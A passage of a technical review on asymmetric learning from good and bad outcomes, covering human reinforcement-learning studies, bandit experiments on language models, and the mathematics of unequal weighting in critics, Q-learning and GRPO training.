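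Godara then compared the models on the human data of Palminteri and colleagues, using the participants who saw both results. The confirmation model fit their choices more closely, but it has three adjustable parameters and the Bayesian model has one. With a penalty for the extra parameters, the Bayesian model scored slightly better on average (22.1 against 23.3, where lower is better) and described most participants best. The difference between the averages was small compared with the variation between participants, which had a standard deviation of more than 10. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that a model with both a bias and a falling learning rate might describe them better.

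The corrected test of Vidal-Perez and colleagues does not rule this explanation out, because its simulated learners have a habit of repeating choices but their learning rates stay fixed. Some of the bias that remained in the test could therefore come from learning that slows down with experience, which Vidal-Perez and colleagues list among the other possible causes of repeated choices.

### Starting expectations and pessimistic learners

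Fitting a model also requires an assumption about what people expect before their first choice. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) argue in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* that wrong assumptions about this are one reason studies disagree about whether people learn more from good or bad feedback.

Suppose a person expects nothing at first and has a learning rate of 0.2 for all surprises. A first reward of 1 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.2. A first result of 0 is no surprise, so it changes nothing. A researcher who assumes that everyone starts at 0.5 would need a learning rate of 0.4 for good surprises and 0 for bad ones to produce the same two changes, and would call the person an extreme optimist. Someone who starts by expecting a reward every time would look like an extreme pessimist for the same reason. Lefebvre and colleagues set the starting value at the midpoint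 because participants had seen average results in a practice session. That is a reasonable guess, but people's starting expectations may differ.

Ni and colleagues tested their idea in two experiments with gains, losses and a mixture of both. The best model included a starting expectation for each person as well as two learning rates, so unequal learning remained part of the explanation. But estimates of its size and direction depend on getting the starting expectation right.

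Experiments have repeatedly found pessimistic learning, including those by Gershman and by Niv and colleagues. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the design used by Niv and colleagues may have contributed to their result, because it included options that differed in risk, as well as forced choices, which could weaken the effect of habit.

Researchers have also reported differences between groups of people. According to the studies that Vidal-Perez and colleagues cite, the tilt towards good news is weaker in people with depression or anxiety, and political conservatives learn more from negative outcomes. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* discusses the hypothesis that learning becomes more confirmatory as teenagers grow older. These differences are open to the same objection as the original finding. For example, if people with obsessive-compulsive disorder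 merely repeat their choices more often than others, the usual analysis would make them appear to learn less from bad outcomes.

### Why a wrong estimate can earn more

Even if confirmatory learning distorts people's estimates, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found that it can increase earnings when choices are partly random, which may help explain why it persists. In one of their examples, a learner chooses between an option that pays 65% of the time and one that pays 35% of the time, and sees both results after each choice. With equal learning rates, its estimates settle around the true values, 0.30 apart. With a rate of 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for disconfirming ones, its estimates move to about 0.8 for the better option and 0.2 for the worse one. Each is wrong by about 0.15, but the gap between them doubles to about 0.60, so a learner whose choices are partly random picks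 the better option more often.

The value of this wider gap depends on how random the choices are. The simulated learner picks option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)/T)

where V₁ and V₂ are its estimates and T sets how random its choices are. If T is 0.3, a gap of 0.30 leads to the better option 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.60 does so 88% of the time. The benefit disappears without any randomness, and it is small when choices are almost entirely random.

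Some simulated learners with learning rates of 0.45 and 0.05 got stuck preferring the worse option, which lowered average earnings. When the researchers simulated the experiment of Palminteri and colleagues, most participants' fitted rates were close to the combinations that earned the most. That result depends on the fitted rates being accurate, so the objections about habit and slowing down apply to it too.

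Godara suggests that biased learners do well in such comparisons because the unbiased learners have fixed learning rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the learners that averaged all past rewards had falling learning rates and still earned less than the biased learners when choices were noisy.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, studied learners that see only the result of their own choice. They let populations of 1,000 simulated learners evolve for 200 generations, each time removing the least successful 5% and giving the most successful 5% an extra descendant. In six of the seven environments with stable rewards, every run produced learners with a higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones. In the seventh, which had the most frequent rewards (45% of the time for one option and 95% for the other),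 64% of runs produced a higher rate for bad surprises. Bad results are rarer there and so more informative. A habit of repeating choices evolved less consistently than unequal learning did. This gives some reason to expect real unequal learning in people, though a simulation is weak evidence about how people evolved.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

It is also hard to infer beliefs from behaviour because the choice formula uses only the difference between the two estimates. Someone who values two options at 0.8 and 0.5 will make the same choices as someone who values them at 0.5 and 0.2, although the first may expect far more reward. Doubling both the gap and the randomness T also leaves the choices unchanged. A fitted model can still give a definite value for each option, but only because the researcher has specified where the estimates start and how they change.

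Godara gives the example of a participant who chose between two options that both paid half the time. The Bayesian model implies that this person ended up with roughly correct estimates for both, whereas the model with unequal rates implies that they greatly overvalued one and undervalued the other. Both models describe people's choices fairly well, but only the model with unequal rates implies that this person had inflated expectations.

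Godara proposes to separate the two with a third option. Suppose a participant's favourite really pays 50% of the time, and the biased model predicts that the participant values it at 70%. The experimenter teaches the participant about a new option that pays 60% of the time, then offers a choice between it and the favourite. Someone with accurate beliefs should usually take the new option, while someone with inflated beliefs should keep the favourite. But a biased learner may come to overvalue the new option too. Teaching it through forced trials might avoid this, if Chambon and colleagues are right that the bias arises only when people choose freely.

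Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a test that uses the variability of rewards. Participants learn about four options, two with a high average reward and two with a low one. Within each pair, one option gives steady rewards and the other gives rewards that vary widely. During training, participants always choose between a high option and a low one and see both results, so they mostly choose the high options and reject the low ones. Then they choose between the two high options, and between the two low ones, without feedback.

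A person with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to the best results of the high options and the worst results of the low ones. Variable options have more extreme results, so this person should prefer the variable option in the high pair and the steady option in the low pair. Someone who just likes risk should prefer the variable option in both pairs. Habit should produce no preference, because participants will have chosen the two options in each pair about equally often. The pattern predicted by confirmation bias would be much better evidence of unequal learning than a fitted learning rate, but it would only show which option people value more. To find out whether people expect more reward than they will get, researchers also need to ask them for a numerical estimate and compare it with the reward they receive.

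## Experiments with language models that learn from outcomes in the prompt

Researchers give a language model the slot-machine task by describing the machines in a prompt, listing what each past choice paid, and asking which machine the model picks next. Then they add the result to the list and ask again. They can fit the same learning rules to the model's choices as they do to people's.

### Claude in the casino

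In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, the task used by Lefebvre and colleagues. The prompt replaced each pair of symbols with two slot machines in one of four casinos, and Claude answered only with the name of a machine.

Over 50 runs, a model with two learning rates fit Claude's choices better than a model with one. The mean rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a much larger imbalance than the 0.36 and 0.22 that Lefebvre and colleagues found in people. Under the resting-point formula, a learner with Claude's rates would value a machine that pays 25% of the time as if it paid 74% of the time, and one that pays 75% of the time as if it paid 96% of the time. The two machines would therefore seem much more alike than they are.

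Two further tasks, with 24 runs each, followed the experiments of Chambon and colleagues. In one, the prompt also listed what the rejected machine would have paid. Claude learned more from bad surprises than good ones about that machine, as people do. In the other task, "someone else" made half of the choices in some blocks. Claude used those results to choose better, but one learning rate was enough to describe how it learned from both good and bad surprises in them. For its own choices, the rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. The rate for good surprises was less than half what it had been in the first task with the same model, so fitted rates seem to depend heavily on the task rather than being a fixed trait of the model.

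### Networks trained only to earn reward

Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on slot-machine games with meta-reinforcement learning. Each game had randomly drawn payout probabilities. The network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input, so it could adapt within a game while its weights stayed fixed. After each game, a standard algorithm adjusted the weights to increase total reward. This algorithm included a critic, which predicts future reward, but it did not emphasise rewards that were better than predicted.

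After 5,000 rounds of training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the networks the same three tasks. The networks earned more than either Claude or people. Their fitted learning rates followed the same pattern, with more learning from good surprises than bad ones about the chosen machine, more from bad surprises than good ones about the rejected machine, and no imbalance when the choice was forced.

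Schubert and colleagues conclude that unequal updating may be a rational way to earn reward in these tasks. But such training is known to produce nearly Bayesian learners, and Godara showed that a Bayesian learner can look biased when its choices are fitted with a model that has fixed learning rates. The networks may therefore have been updating unequally, or they may have been learning less from each result as evidence built up. In either case, choices can look asymmetric without an asymmetric training rule.

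### What later studies measured

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran a set of psychological tests, including the four-casino task, on 35 language models. They defined optimism bias as the learning rate for good surprises minus the rate for bad ones, and estimated it from ten runs per model. They report a very strong optimism bias in the seven best-known models, naming only Google's text-bison as an exception. The seven included the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had no training on human feedback, so the bias doesn't seem to require that kind of training.

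However, this measure is a poor guide to how far a learner overrates a machine, because the resting point depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. Rates of 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 0.4 and lead a learner to value a 25% machine at 38%. Rates of 0.27 and 0.04 differ by only 0.23 but lead to a value of 69%.

Another CogBench task asked models how confident they were that each choice was the best one. The scores don't directly reveal overconfidence, because the scoring first stretches each model's ratings to fill the whole range from 0 to 1. A model that always gives ratings between 0.8 and 0.9 gets the same score as one that makes the same choices with ratings between 0.3 and 0.4.

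In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested four language models on five tasks that showed the results of both chosen and rejected machines. With a neutral prompt, the average learning rates were 0.48 for results that confirmed the model's choice and 0.17 for results that didn't. If a machine had a 25% chance of reward, a learner with these rates would estimate that chance at 49% while choosing the machine and at 10% while rejecting it.

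Hayes and colleagues mainly set out to test for another bias, in which a model values a machine by how it compared with its partner rather than by what it paid. They found that two learning rates could reproduce part of this bias too, because a high confirming rate makes the fitted learner repeat its choices. Their fits allowed for a preference for the first machine listed, which the language models clearly had, but not for a habit of repeating choices, so some of the difference between the two rates could have come from other causes of repetition.

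Most studies from 2025 and 2026 addressed other questions. Horowitz and Plonsky studied reactions to rare outcomes (*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, 2025). Li, Zhang and colleagues used psychological tests of gambling and card sorting (*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, 2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how willing models are to try uncertain options (*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, 2025). Guiomar, Torre and colleagues studied how models gather and combine evidence (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026). Wang, Ward and Zhang tested whether models get stuck on one option (*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, 2026).

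| Study | Models | Task | What the researchers fitted | Separate rates for good and bad surprises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Claude 1.3 | Pairs of slot machines | Learning rates, randomness | Yes |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | 35 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Four casinos | Learning rates, randomness | Yes |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat, Mixtral | Five slot-machine tasks | Learning rates, relative valuation, randomness, preference for the first option | Yes, as confirming and disconfirming rates |
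| Horowitz and Plonsky | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Two options, both results shown | No learning rates; comparison with simple strategies | No |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Iowa Gambling Task | One learning rate, loss aversion, sensitivity to outcomes, consistency | No |
| Li and colleagues | The same five | Card sorting | Sensitivity to reward and to punishment, consistency | Partly: separate sensitivities to "correct" and "incorrect" |
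| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Two machines with stable rewards, four with drifting rewards | A learning rate that depends on uncertainty, randomness, exploration, habit | No |
| Guiomar and colleagues | A broad set, including GPT-5 | Finding the one biased button among four | Memory, strategy, choice bias | No |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 | Two planets that may hold gold | One learning rate, randomness | No |

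The newest model in these studies with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises is a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The later work can still help explain the early results, because it shows other ways a model might seem to ignore bad outcomes.

### Unequal learning or stubbornness?

Wang and colleagues had each model choose between two planets 100 times, and repeated this 200 times per condition. In one condition, both planets yielded gold on a quarter of visits. At the least random sampling setting, the models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of failures. In at least 90% of runs, they made at least 80% of their visits to one planet. This did not reduce the gold they could expect, since the planets were equally good. People in an earlier experiment, however, divided their visits about evenly.

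A low learning rate for bad surprises could produce this behaviour, but Wang and colleagues explain it with a single learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.22 in this condition, and nearly deterministic choice. Their explanation depends on the estimates starting at zero. One success raises a planet's estimate above zero, and each later failure removes only a fraction of it, so it never returns to zero. If the other planet has not yet given a reward, its estimate is still zero, and a learner that always picks the higher estimate never switches to it.

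Schubert and colleagues started their estimates at the average reward, which is 0.5 if a win counts as 1. With equal learning rates of 0.2, a win raises a machine's estimate to 0.6 and a loss then lowers it to 0.48, below the 0.5 of an untried machine. In this version, only unequal rates or some other cause of repetition can explain why a model stays after a loss. With Claude's fitted rates, a win raises the estimate to 0.935, and it takes six losses in a row to bring it below 0.5. The same tendency to stay after a loss can therefore imply a large imbalance between the rates or none, depending on where the researcher starts the estimates.

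These accounts differ on whether the model overrates the option it favours. A learner with learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would value a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time at 0.74. A learner with a single rate would average the correct estimate of 0.25, even though it tends to repeat its choices.

However, the single-rate account, as Wang and colleagues fitted it, predicts much more switching than the real models showed. They capped how deterministic the fitted choices could be, at a level equivalent to a randomness T of 0.2 in the choice formula given earlier, and nearly all their fits reached that cap. If one planet has an estimate of 0.25 and the other has 0, the formula with T at 0.2 predicts that the model picks the first only 78% of the time. Hayes and colleagues found a T of about 0.05 during learning, which would raise that prediction to 99%. More deterministic choice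 could therefore explain the difference, but so could a habit of repeating choices, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

Adding a habit term might not separate habit from unequal learning. Zhang and colleagues included one and found that, in the task with two machines, language models answering without reasoning had a weaker habit than people. But they also fitted three standard slot-machine algorithms that have no habit built in, and estimated a habit in all of them. These algorithms tend to stick with the machine that looks best until new results change the ranking. When choices are nearly deterministic, a habit term can therefore pick up the effects of ordinary learning, just as unequal learning rates can pick up the effects of habit.

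Forgetting is another possible explanation. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces separate learning rates with a single rate and a gradual loss of information about unchosen options. If the estimated value of an unchosen option fades, the preferred option can stay ahead without being overestimated.

These explanations should be easier to separate in language models than in people. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that human experiments are usually too short to separate habit from unequal learning, but researchers can run the same model thousands of times. Researchers could also use the test that Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose, which compares preferences for steady and variable rewards.

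### Copying earlier attempts

Language models may also repeat choices because they tend to copy what is in the prompt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues studied this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), using programming tasks and a simulated science course in which the prompt listed a model's earlier attempts with their scores. Seeing earlier attempts improved later ones. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers removed the scores or replaced them with random numbers. In programming, it was only slightly smaller when they reversed the scores so that bad attempts appeared good.

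They then measured copying, using ten earlier programs for each task. Without these programs in the prompt, 16.3% of the model's new programs matched one of the ten by chance. Showing them without scores raised this to 34.3%. In that condition, the model reproduced the worst program in 3.1% of its answers and the best in 1.8%. Adding the true scores changed these figures to 2.5% for the worst and 3.0% for the best. The scores therefore shifted copying towards better programs, but the researchers estimated that this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program at all.

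*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that models learned poorly when the prompt kept both successes and failures, but well when it kept only successes. This fits the account above, since listing failures could do more harm than good if models tend to copy whatever they see.

In a slot-machine prompt, every visit adds a line with the machine's name, whatever the machine paid. If the model tends to copy that name, a loss discourages it from choosing the machine, but the added line encourages it to choose the machine again, so the fitted learning rate for bad surprises may come out low. Copying could also help explain why the imbalance disappeared when "someone else" was playing, because those visits were divided equally between the two machines and the effects of copying may have largely cancelled out.

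Copying can't be the whole explanation, because rewards guide choices in slot-machine tasks. The models that Hayes and colleagues tested picked the better machine about 75% of the time with the neutral prompt, even though the machines' letters and order were random. Researchers could measure how much copying contributes by randomising or removing the payouts in these prompts, as Kwon and colleagues did with scores.

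### When bad outcomes have a large effect

In other tasks, models react strongly to bad outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky gave models a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The gamble lost 0.1 points on average, but the models took it on 74% to 90% of trials, which looks like optimism. When the gamble was reversed, so that it lost 1 point 90% of the time and paid 10 points otherwise, it gained 0.1 points on average, but the models took it on only 14% to 49% of trials.

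A learner that generally gives more weight to good news than to bad should tend to take both gambles. With learning rates of 0.36 for good news and 0.22 for bad, it would value the first gamble at about 0.30 points and the second at about 0.70. The models seem to have relied on the latest result instead. They mostly avoided the first gamble on the trial after a loss of 10 points, then quickly returned to it. A rule that picks whichever option gave more points last time matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how it received the history, compared with 67% of people's choices.

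Li and colleagues found signs that language models give more weight to bad outcomes. In their version of the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer larger immediate rewards but pay less in the long run because of heavy penalties. All five models did better than the 120 people who took the test. Four of them had higher fitted loss aversion than people, and GPT-4o had about the same. Loss aversion depends on whether an outcome is below zero, whereas asymmetric learning depends on whether it is below expectations. A card that pays 50 when the player expected 80 is a bad surprise but not a loss. We therefore can't infer the ratio of the learning rates for good and bad surprises from this result, but it doesn't support the idea that these models ignore bad outcomes.

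The card-sorting test comes closer to measuring that ratio. Players have to discover an unstated rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes without warning. Most of the models were more sensitive than people to both kinds of feedback, but DeepSeek-R1 was less sensitive than people to "correct" and more sensitive to "incorrect". Because a single "incorrect" is good evidence of a rule change, reacting strongly to it may be sensible in this task rather than a sign of general pessimism.

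The most common error among the other four models was applying an old rule. Even a perfect player usually makes this error once whenever the rule changes, so accurate players will mostly make errors of this kind, and the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the models were slow to drop old rules.

### Reasoning before answering

The studies that found strong asymmetry required an immediate answer. Current models often reason first, which can change how they use evidence. Guiomar and colleagues asked models to find which of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, when the other three did so half the time. After 15 tries without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose a button that had, on average, a 52% chance of being the right one, given the evidence it had collected. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. The colours weren't rewards, so the task can't show whether models learn more from good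 news than from bad. But it does show that a learning pattern fitted to immediate answers may be a poor guide to how a model learns when it reasons first.

Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning also made models more likely to try uncertain machines. With two machines and stable rewards, some models did this as much as people or more, but with four machines and drifting rewards, all the models did it less than people. This matters for overrating because a model can correct a wrong estimate of a neglected machine only by trying it again.

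Reasoning may also weaken other biases. Hayes and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, asking models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing almost eliminated the relative-value bias. Asking for these estimates might do the same for any imbalance between learning rates. Comparing the estimates with the true payouts would also show directly whether a model overrates the machine it favours.

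### From prompts to weights

All these experiments show how a trained model uses its prompt. During training, the model may never see its rewards as text, and weight updates may not treat good and bad outcomes the way the model does in a prompt. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks with a symmetric rule, and the networks still made choices that looked asymmetric. In principle, a training rule that gives successes extra weight could also produce a model that weighs the successes and failures in its prompt equally.

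Experiments that show models their failures and then offer them paid contracts test more directly how well a coding agent predicts its own success. We could not infer this from slot-machine choices, even if they proved that models learn unequally from good and bad outcomes.

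## Mathematics: where unequal weighting can enter the training of networks

Asymmetric learning inflates a stored estimate, so it could do the same in a network only if some part of the training loop stores an estimate of reward and weights good and bad feedback unequally when updating it. Critics and reward models store such estimates, but a policy stores only the probabilities of responses, which unequal weights affect differently.

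### Critics

Developers usually fit a critic with squared error, which adjusts the network in proportion to the gap between the reward and the critic's prediction. The proportion is the same whether the reward was above or below the prediction. This is the one-line learning rule with a single learning rate, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction settles on the mean reward.

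A critic can still be wrong. For example, it will predict too little reward if the policy improves quickly and the critic lags behind. But squared error itself penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

Some critics weight errors unequally by design. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) wanted to train a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a log of a robot's movements. The critic should then estimate the value of the best recorded action rather than the average one. Taking the highest estimate over all possible actions is risky, because the critic may be badly wrong about actions that nobody has tried. Implicit Q-learning instead fits an expectile over the recorded actions, which gives more weight to actions that are better than the current estimate. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026)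 gives 0.7 as a typical setting, meaning a weight of 0.7 on positive errors and 0.3 on negative ones.

The simplest way to do this would be to fit the expectile directly to the recorded outcomes, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a high outcome may be a "lucky" sample rather than the result of a good action. Suppose half of the recorded choices are action A, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and half are action B, which gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the expectile of all the rewards is 0.69, which is higher than the average reward of either action.

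Implicit Q-learning avoids this with two networks. One learns the average reward of each action by ordinary squared error, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The other takes the expectile of those two averages, which is 0.475. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, if both networks fit perfectly, this estimate never exceeds the value of the best action in the record, however unequal the weights. They also use the lower of two separately trained estimates for each action, which biases the result downward. An unequal loss therefore need not make a critic overrate anything, as long as the weighting applies to differences between actions and not to luck.

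### Overestimates from equal updates

Critics can also be too optimistic when they treat good and bad surprises alike. Q-learning, the older method that implicit Q-learning modifies, keeps an estimate for every action in every situation. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next, usually reduced a little because later rewards count for less. It uses the same learning rate whether the target is above or below the estimate. The estimates can still become too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one that is too high.

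Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate the size of this effect when all actions are equally good. If each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the highest of *m* estimates is too high by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also prove, without assuming independent errors, that if the errors sum to zero across the actions and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(*m* − 1)). With four actions and an average squared error of 0.03, the overestimate is at least 0.1, even though the average of the four estimates is exactly right.

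The error then spreads, because an inflated estimate for one situation becomes part of the target for the situations that lead to it. In practice, the error raises some values more than others, so it can change the policy, whereas an equal increase in all values would not.

The classic remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. It picks the action that looks best in the first set and takes that action's value from the second. An action that looks good by luck in the first set is no more likely than any other to look good in the second, so the bias disappears in the example with equally good actions.

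Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version of this on Atari video games by comparing the value estimates of a standard deep Q-network with the rewards its trained policy collected. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, the network's scores fell when the overestimation began. Their modified network, Double DQN, produced much more accurate estimates and played better on several games. It takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share some errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial remedy.

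Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate guarantees for how quickly Q-learning corrects estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low. The guaranteed rate can be slower for estimates that are too high. In one example, the reward for each of two actions is always 0, so both estimates should be 0. The learner starts with estimates of −20 for the first action and 1 for the second. It updates the first action nine times as often as the second, uses a learning rate of 0.05, and multiplies the next situation's value by 0.9.

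On average, the large negative error is gone after about 69 updates, but the small positive error takes nearly 1,400 updates to halve. The second action's estimate is always the maximum, so its target is 90% of its current value, and it falls very slowly. It also pulls the first action's estimate above 0. Someone who saw only these estimates might conclude that the learner learns little from bad surprises, although its learning rate is the same for good and bad ones.

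Lee compares upper limits on the two kinds of error, and says that this doesn't prove that Q-learning always errs upwards. The example is also favourable, since the learner rarely updates the action it overrates. But Q-learning is still a clear case of overestimating future reward by selecting the highest estimate rather than through asymmetric learning. The usual critic in language-model training predicts the average reward of the current policy and takes no maximum, so it doesn't have this bias.

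### Policies trained without a critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save the resources a critic needs. The algorithm's only estimate of reward is the average score of a group of responses. If a single prompt has a pass/fail check and the policy passes with probability p, a success has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has an advantage of −p. Unequal weighting multiplies the advantages of successes by w₊ and those of failures by w₋.

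Let S be the average change in the network's parameters that makes a successful response more likely, and let F be the same for a failed response. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so the average update is

w₊ × p(1 − p)S − w₋ × p(1 − p)F

The two directions are linked, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1 and the policy can't make every response more likely at once. In symbols, pS + (1 − p)F = 0. Replacing F with −pS/(1 − p) gives

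(w₊(1 − p) + w₋p) × pS

The last part, pS, points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The weights appear only in the factor in front of it, so they change the length of the step but not its direction. With a weight of 2 on successes and 1 on failures, the step is 1.75 times as long as usual for a prompt that the policy passes a quarter of the time, and 1.25 times as long for one that it passes three quarters of the time.

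| Success rate | Step with weights 2 and 1 | Step with weights 1 and 2 | Step when only successes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

Extra weight on successes therefore shifts effort towards hard prompts, and extra weight on failures shifts it towards easy ones. All prompts share one network, so this shift can change what the model learns overall. But the goal for any one prompt is still to pass every time. Using the method in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) for working out what such updates maximise, a weight of 2 on successes and 1 on failures maximises 2p − p²/2 instead of the pass rate p. Both are highest when p = 1.

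Standard GRPO already changes the balance between prompts more than this. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores effectively multiplies each prompt's step by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. This factor is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, even though the algorithm treats successes and failures equally.

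A human-style learner that learns twice as fast from good feedback as from bad would come to value an option that succeeds a quarter of the time at 0.40. GRPO has no equivalent of this inflated value, because it computes the group average from fresh responses each time. If the policy passes a quarter of the time, that average is 0.25 in expectation, however good and bad feedback are weighted. A policy can still learn to claim that it is likely to succeed, if responses containing such claims pass more often. But the derivation covers these claims like any other text, so unequal weights would only change how fast the policy learns to write them.

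### What small groups and optimisers change

The derivation describes an average over many responses, whereas a real group may contain only four or eight. The model learns nothing from groups in which every response passes or every response fails, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the remaining groups are unrepresentative. If the policy passes a quarter of the time, groups of four that contain both results have an average success rate of 0.36. In those groups, the baseline is therefore too high by 0.11 on average, and the advantage is too low by the same amount. For a prompt that the policy passes three quarters of the time, the baseline is too low by 0.11 and the advantage too high.

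In one sense, GRPO overestimates a model's success rate on hard prompts, but only in the groups that produce an update, and it discards the estimate afterwards. Yang and colleagues argue that these errors make a model learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones, and they propose a correction. They also note that the baseline is unbiased across all groups. Groups with identical results contribute no update, so averaging over all groups gives the same direction as before, but the step is three quarters as long for groups of four. This also holds with unequal weights. Small groups make training noisier, but they don't cause extra weight on successes to change the training goal.

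The optimiser matters more. Developers commonly use Adam, which rescales the change to each parameter according to how large its recent changes have been. Decugis and colleagues trace how this affects tokens (words or parts of words) that don't appear in any sampled response. Each success pushes the probability of such a token down slightly, and each failure pushes it up. With equal weights these pushes cancel, but extra weight on successes leaves a small net push downwards. In plain gradient descent this hardly matters, because the push is proportional to the token's tiny probability, but Adam enlarges it until all the unsampled tokens move by about the same amount. Unequal weights can therefore make a policy's responses more or less varied, which is different from inflating an estimate of reward.

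The same mechanism lets a critic's errors affect training. If a critic predicts too much reward, every advantage is too low. The resulting pushes cancel out on average over fresh responses, for the same reason that pS and (1 − p)F do, but with Adam they may not. Decugis and colleagues expect a critic that overestimates success to make the policy's choice of tokens more random, and one that underestimates it to make the policy settle on a few responses.

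### What old samples and clipping change

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often reuse a batch for several updates or train on responses from a slightly older policy. The link between S and F then no longer holds, because the responses don't occur as often as the current policy would produce them. Extra weight on successes can then change the direction of the update as well as its length.

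One common way to favour successes is to lower the baseline. If the group average is 0.25 and the developer subtracts only 0.15, a success has an advantage of 0.85 instead of 0.75, and a failure has −0.15 instead of −0.25. Every response, including the failures, gets the same extra credit of 0.10. This credit cancels out on fresh responses, but on old ones it makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the older policy produced. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes it as imitation of the older version. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that guaranteeing stable training this way generally requires a baseline so low that no response has a negative advantage. The algorithm then no longer learns to avoid failures as such.

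In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) interpret this imitation as a form of pessimism. They study updates that use old responses, a KL penalty and a lowered baseline. They prove that, under some technical conditions, these updates lead to the same policy as maximising reward against an opponent who picks the reward function that is worst for the policy among those that roughly fit the data. A policy trained this way avoids responses whose high reward is only a guess. Lowering the baseline therefore acts as pessimism about anything the old responses don't cover, even though giving successes more weight and failures less looks like optimism.

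Clipping also treats good and bad responses unequally when developers reuse a batch. PPO and GRPO compare each response's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and stop learning from the response once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction. Under the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with a limit of 0.2, a good response stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a bad one stops once it has become 20% less likely.

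However, the limits don't apply to changes in the wrong direction. If a bad response has become 50% more likely, the algorithm pushes it back down with 1.5 times the usual strength, but if a good response has become 50% less likely, it pushes it back up with only half the usual strength. So if anything, the rule gives more weight to correcting failures. This doesn't affect the first update on a fresh batch, because every ratio is still 1.

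### What graded rewards change

With pass/fail rewards, unequal weights do not change how methods rank, because there are only two scores. Multiplying the advantages of successes by 2 moves the two scores further apart, but a method that passes more often still has the higher average. With three or more possible scores, unequal weights also change the relative distances between them, which can change the ranking.

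Suppose a policy has two methods of answering a prompt and uses them equally often. The steady method always scores 0.6. The variable method scores 1 half of the time and 0.1 the other half, so it averages 0.55. The baseline is the policy's average score, 0.575. With equal weights, the average advantage is 0.025 for the steady method and −0.025 for the variable one, so training favours the steady method. If positive advantages count double, the steady method's average advantage rises to 0.05 and the variable method's rises to (2 × 0.425 − 0.475) / 2, or about 0.19. Training then favours the variable method, even though its average score is lower.

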